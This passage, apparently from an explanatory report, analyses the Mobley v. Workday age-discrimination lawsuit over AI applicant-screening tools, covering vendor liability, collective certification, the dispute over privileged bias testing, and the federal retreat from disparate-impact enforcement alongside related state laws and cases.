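Federal discrimination law covers an employer's agents, which can include a company that takes over a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley alleged that Workday's software did this by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Lin contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age so it can refuse to interview the older ones. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because the employer chose the rule. Epstein Becker Green quotes her as writing that distinguishing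 between software and human decision-makers "would potentially gut" discrimination law.

The ruling means that Mobley's allegations would be enough to make Workday liable if he could prove them. It doesn't establish that Workday is liable, or that every vendor is liable for what its customers do.

The quick rejections suggest that nobody read the application, but a knockout question can also reject someone in seconds. If the employer wrote that question, Workday is in the same position as the maker of the spreadsheet.

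The number of rejections isn't conclusive either. The plaintiffs cite testimony from a Workday witness that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, independently of the others, someone who sent 100 would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offers (0.924¹⁰⁰). Among a million such people, about 370 would get none by luck alone. Real applicants also differ in their qualifications and in how much competition they face for the jobs they choose. Mobley's record was a good reason to let him look for evidence, but proof of disparate impact has to come from data on many applicants.

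### One recommendation system as a "unified policy"

Mobley next asked to bring the age claim on behalf of others. Under the federal law on age discrimination, people with similar claims can sue together in a collective action, but each person must choose to join. A judge first decides whether lawyers can notify possible members. Once both sides have gathered evidence, the judge looks much more closely at whether the claims belong together. Lin allowed the notices in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) rightly called the test for allowing them a low bar.

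The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, if:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application;
- the result was not a recommendation to hire;
- the employer received that result, or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

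These people applied for different jobs at different companies, so Lin had to explain what they had in common. To win, they must identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparate impact on older applicants. Lin reasoned that if the practice is Workday's recommendation system, the same evidence about how it works and whom it favours applies to everyone it scored. She therefore treated the system as a "unified policy", even though employers may give its scores different weight.

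Workday objected that the effect would vary between employers. Lin replied that this happens in nearly every large disparate impact case. In an earlier lawsuit over promotions at Costco, for example, some regions showed no sign of discrimination, but a nationwide analysis was justified because top management set the company's practices.

Workday also argued that some applicants were unqualified. But the harm at this stage is having to compete on unequal terms, so applicants who want the court to stop the practice don't need to show that they would have got the job. Their qualifications could matter later, when the court decides whether to award anyone money.

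The reasoning about common evidence could also hurt the plaintiffs. If Workday's system had a passing ratio for age when all positions were pooled but failing ratios in many individual positions, as pymetrics's did for race, applicants who had to prove a net effect across all employers might lose even though the tool harmed many of them. Analysing each position separately would reveal the failing ratios, but it would also support Workday's argument that the claims don't belong together.

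The more basic objection is that "Workday's AI" may not be one system. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), by Seyfarth, a law firm that advises employers, criticises the court for referring to an "AI recommendation system" without defining it. Workday's Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a job advert with those in an application and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Two other tools, Spotlight and Fetch, came with HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, while Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. In July 2025, Lin allowed the collective to include people screened by HiredScore's features, and left the differences between the products for later.

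The complaint also mentions the Workday Assessment Connector, which it links to pymetrics. Workday's lawyers said the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI, but they had offered no evidence of this by May 2025.

### Workday's answer: the customers decide

Workday uses the human-in-the-loop claim as a legal defence. It says that it doesn't recommend applicants or screen them out, that its customers can switch the AI features on or off and ignore the results, and that people at each employer decide whom to reject.

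In 2025, Lin assumed for the sake of argument that the software could not reject anyone without some employer involvement. She found that Mobley's claim could still go ahead because it requires only that the software take part in the decision. A "low" match label might count as a refusal to recommend applicants even if a recruiter is the one who rejects them. She left open whether a "good" label would also count.

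That seems the right approach, because knowing that a person made the final decision doesn't show how much a score affected it. In the experiments on reviewers, a biased tool could shift the results even when people often overruled it. The court would need to know how recruiters used Workday's labels, including whether they opened files marked "low" and how often they interviewed those applicants.

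Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings in which Workday renewed its defence on November 10, 2026. One opposes the plaintiffs' September request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. The other asks Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that for the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

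This last argument is serious. Workday says that 112 of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not. By that count, fewer than one in five of these employers could have used the features. People who joined the case had little way of knowing whether an employer had switched them on, since an application page on Workday's platform may look the same either way.

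Workday also argues, less persuasively, that the applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from both groups of employers. Suppose a tool cuts older applicants' chance of an interview from 4% to 2%. An older applicant who sends 50 applications to each group would expect one interview from employers that use the tool and two from those that don't. A few people's records can't reliably show such a difference, especially if the lawyers chose people whom almost every employer had rejected.

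A much better test would compare outcomes for older and younger applicants to the same employer before and after it switched the feature on. If the gap between the two groups grew at these employers but not at similar ones that left the feature off, the tool would be a likely cause. But the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years or work history could stand in for age. The expert also gave no opinion on causation. These omissions could be a major problem for the age claim.

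A hearing on both requests is set for March 9, 2027. If Lin breaks up the collective, its members would have to pursue their claims individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Few probably would, because proving a statistical pattern could cost far more than one person might win. Like the 2025 order, such a ruling would not establish whether the tool was fair.

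### Whether applicants can bring age claims at all

Workday also argued that the federal age law doesn't let applicants sue over disparate impact. The relevant clause refers to employees, but the matching clause in Title VII also names applicants. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have accepted this argument, but Lin rejected it in March 2026. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Bussing (2026) summed up that month's order as "not much, carry on" and thought press coverage had exaggerated its importance.

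She is right about this lawsuit, since the order mainly allowed an existing claim to continue. But the legal question matters a lot to older jobseekers. If courts decide it against them, they could challenge a biased screening tool under federal law only by proving intent. In July, Lin refused to let Workday take the question to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, before the case ends, according to Law360's case updates page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday could still raise it in a later appeal.

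On June 22, Lin also let claims under California's civil rights law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, report that the plaintiffs had shown a sufficient link to the state by alleging that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Workday had argued that the state's law did not apply, but Lin said at a hearing that this reasoning would instead expose the company to the laws of every other state and country.

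Some coverage overstated what the June ruling decided. Lin had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could represent a class, but ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reported that a class action would now be heard in court.

### What the plaintiffs could and couldn't obtain

An auditor usually sees only what a vendor or employer agrees to provide. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents and question the other side's witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. Mobley's lawyers have obtained internal documents, testimony and a list of Workday's customers this way. If the plaintiffs win, the court can order Workday to change its practices and pay compensation. New York City's audit law requires neither after a bad audit result.

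But the plaintiffs have not obtained some of the most useful evidence. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday could withhold its internal bias tests under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. Workday had said that its lawyers selected the data and that the tests were run to inform legal advice. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) adds that Workday did not lose this protection by stating in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias. A vendor can therefore advertise that it tests for bias and keep the results secret.

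It's unclear how far the protection extends. PYMNTS, summarising an article from the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, says Workday had to produce the historical data behind its bias audits, but Maatman and colleagues say the privilege covered the bias-testing data. The two accounts may refer to different datasets.

The ruling gives companies a reason to have lawyers run their most thorough tests, as Maatman and colleagues advise. This is sensible for a company that fears a lawsuit, and legal privilege may encourage some companies to test more honestly, because a bad result won't immediately become evidence against them. But an applicant might then see only a public audit with a favourable ratio, while the vendor's lawyers keep the results of a more careful test confidential. There is no evidence that Workday has done this.

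Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. The customers own the data under Workday's contract, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). The contract allows Workday to release the data under a court order, and in 2025 Lin had inferred from this that Workday could probably help identify people for the notices. Beeler decided that the same provision did not give Workday legal control of the data, because Workday could not demand the data from customers whenever it wanted. Some employers that received demands from the plaintiffs told them to ask Workday, while Workday directed them to the employers.

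The plaintiffs won access to certain records about Workday's own workforce, including its annual reports to the government on employees' race and sex. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so these records could show what the company knew about possible disparities. But they are a poor substitute for applicant data, because they cover the people who work at Workday and not those its software turned away.

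### Time, money and a large case

By the hearing in March 2027, the case will be just over four years old and still not have reached a trial on whether Workday's tools discriminate. Some of the delay came from arguments over who could sue, but the judge has also blamed the plaintiffs' lawyers. In January 2026, two days before their request for a class action was due, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited evidence in its *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that they had been "asleep at the wheel". They had received the customer list in October but had not sent those customers any demands for evidence. They also seemed to have left whole sets of documents undownloaded for months.

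According to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026), the lawyers disputed this and said they were talking with others about joining the case, including the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of an advocacy group for older Americans. Workday had also been slow to provide some material, and the judge expected to grant some extra time.

Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform during the period at issue. The judge did not accept this as a reason not to notify people, because alleged harm to many people doesn't shield a company from a lawsuit. But the plaintiffs need lawyers and experts who can analyse records from hundreds of employers, which would strain most legal teams. A court order in 2028 would also do little for someone who needed a job in 2020, and Workday can keep selling its tools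 in the meantime.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2024, the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley's argument that discrimination law could apply to Workday. In early 2025, under the Trump administration, the agency removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website, including the document that warned employers that they could be liable for vendors' tools.

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026) covers alongside the Workday case. The order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to review their pending cases. That September, the EEOC moved to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion on Title VII went further.

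These changes bind federal agencies but not judges, and private plaintiffs can still sue. Someone with a Title VII claim has to complain to the EEOC first, but can go to court even if the agency does nothing. The Justice Department's opinion is also less of a threat to Mobley's age claim, because it doesn't cover the age discrimination law.

Applicants still lose a lot without the EEOC. The agency can demand records during an investigation, before a judge certifies a class, and one of its commissioners can open an investigation without a complaint from an applicant. Private lawyers need a client who suspects discrimination and a case large enough to justify the cost.

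States can fill part of the gap. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups, even if the employer didn't intend it. If the plaintiffs' reading of California law holds up in court, it could help applicants outside the state challenge tools that vendors run from California. But protection will vary with where the applicant, employer and vendor are, and state laws will add little protection if agencies rarely investigate violations, as has happened with New York City's audit law.

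### Cases that don't need a disparate impact

The EEOC's settlement with iTutorGroup, a group of online tutoring companies, involved a much simpler kind of discrimination. The agency alleged that the group had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, which excluded more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States. The companies denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000, equivalent to about $1,800 for each of 200 applicants. The claim was of intentional discrimination, so the retreat from disparate impact would not prevent similar claims. Such claims are also easier to prove, because the age limits would be in the code. A model that learned to prefer recent graduates could exclude many of the same people without an explicit age limit.

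In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, two jobseekers argue that the scores Eightfold gives applicants are consumer reports, a legal category that includes credit reports and background checks. Their claim does not depend on showing discrimination. Eightfold denies breaking the law. If the jobseekers are right, an employer would need an applicant's permission to obtain a score and would have to provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. The applicant could then dispute errors, much as under Colorado's new law, without needing data on thousands of other applicants. However, correcting errors may not remove discrimination, since a score based on accurate information can still be discriminatory.

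Mills writes that since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, and calls this the strictest rule of its kind in the United States. The rule's practical effect may be modest, because employers could already be liable for discriminatory tools bought from a vendor. As Mills describes it, the rule would stop an employer from blaming the software, but a vendor like Workday could still say that the employer made the decision.
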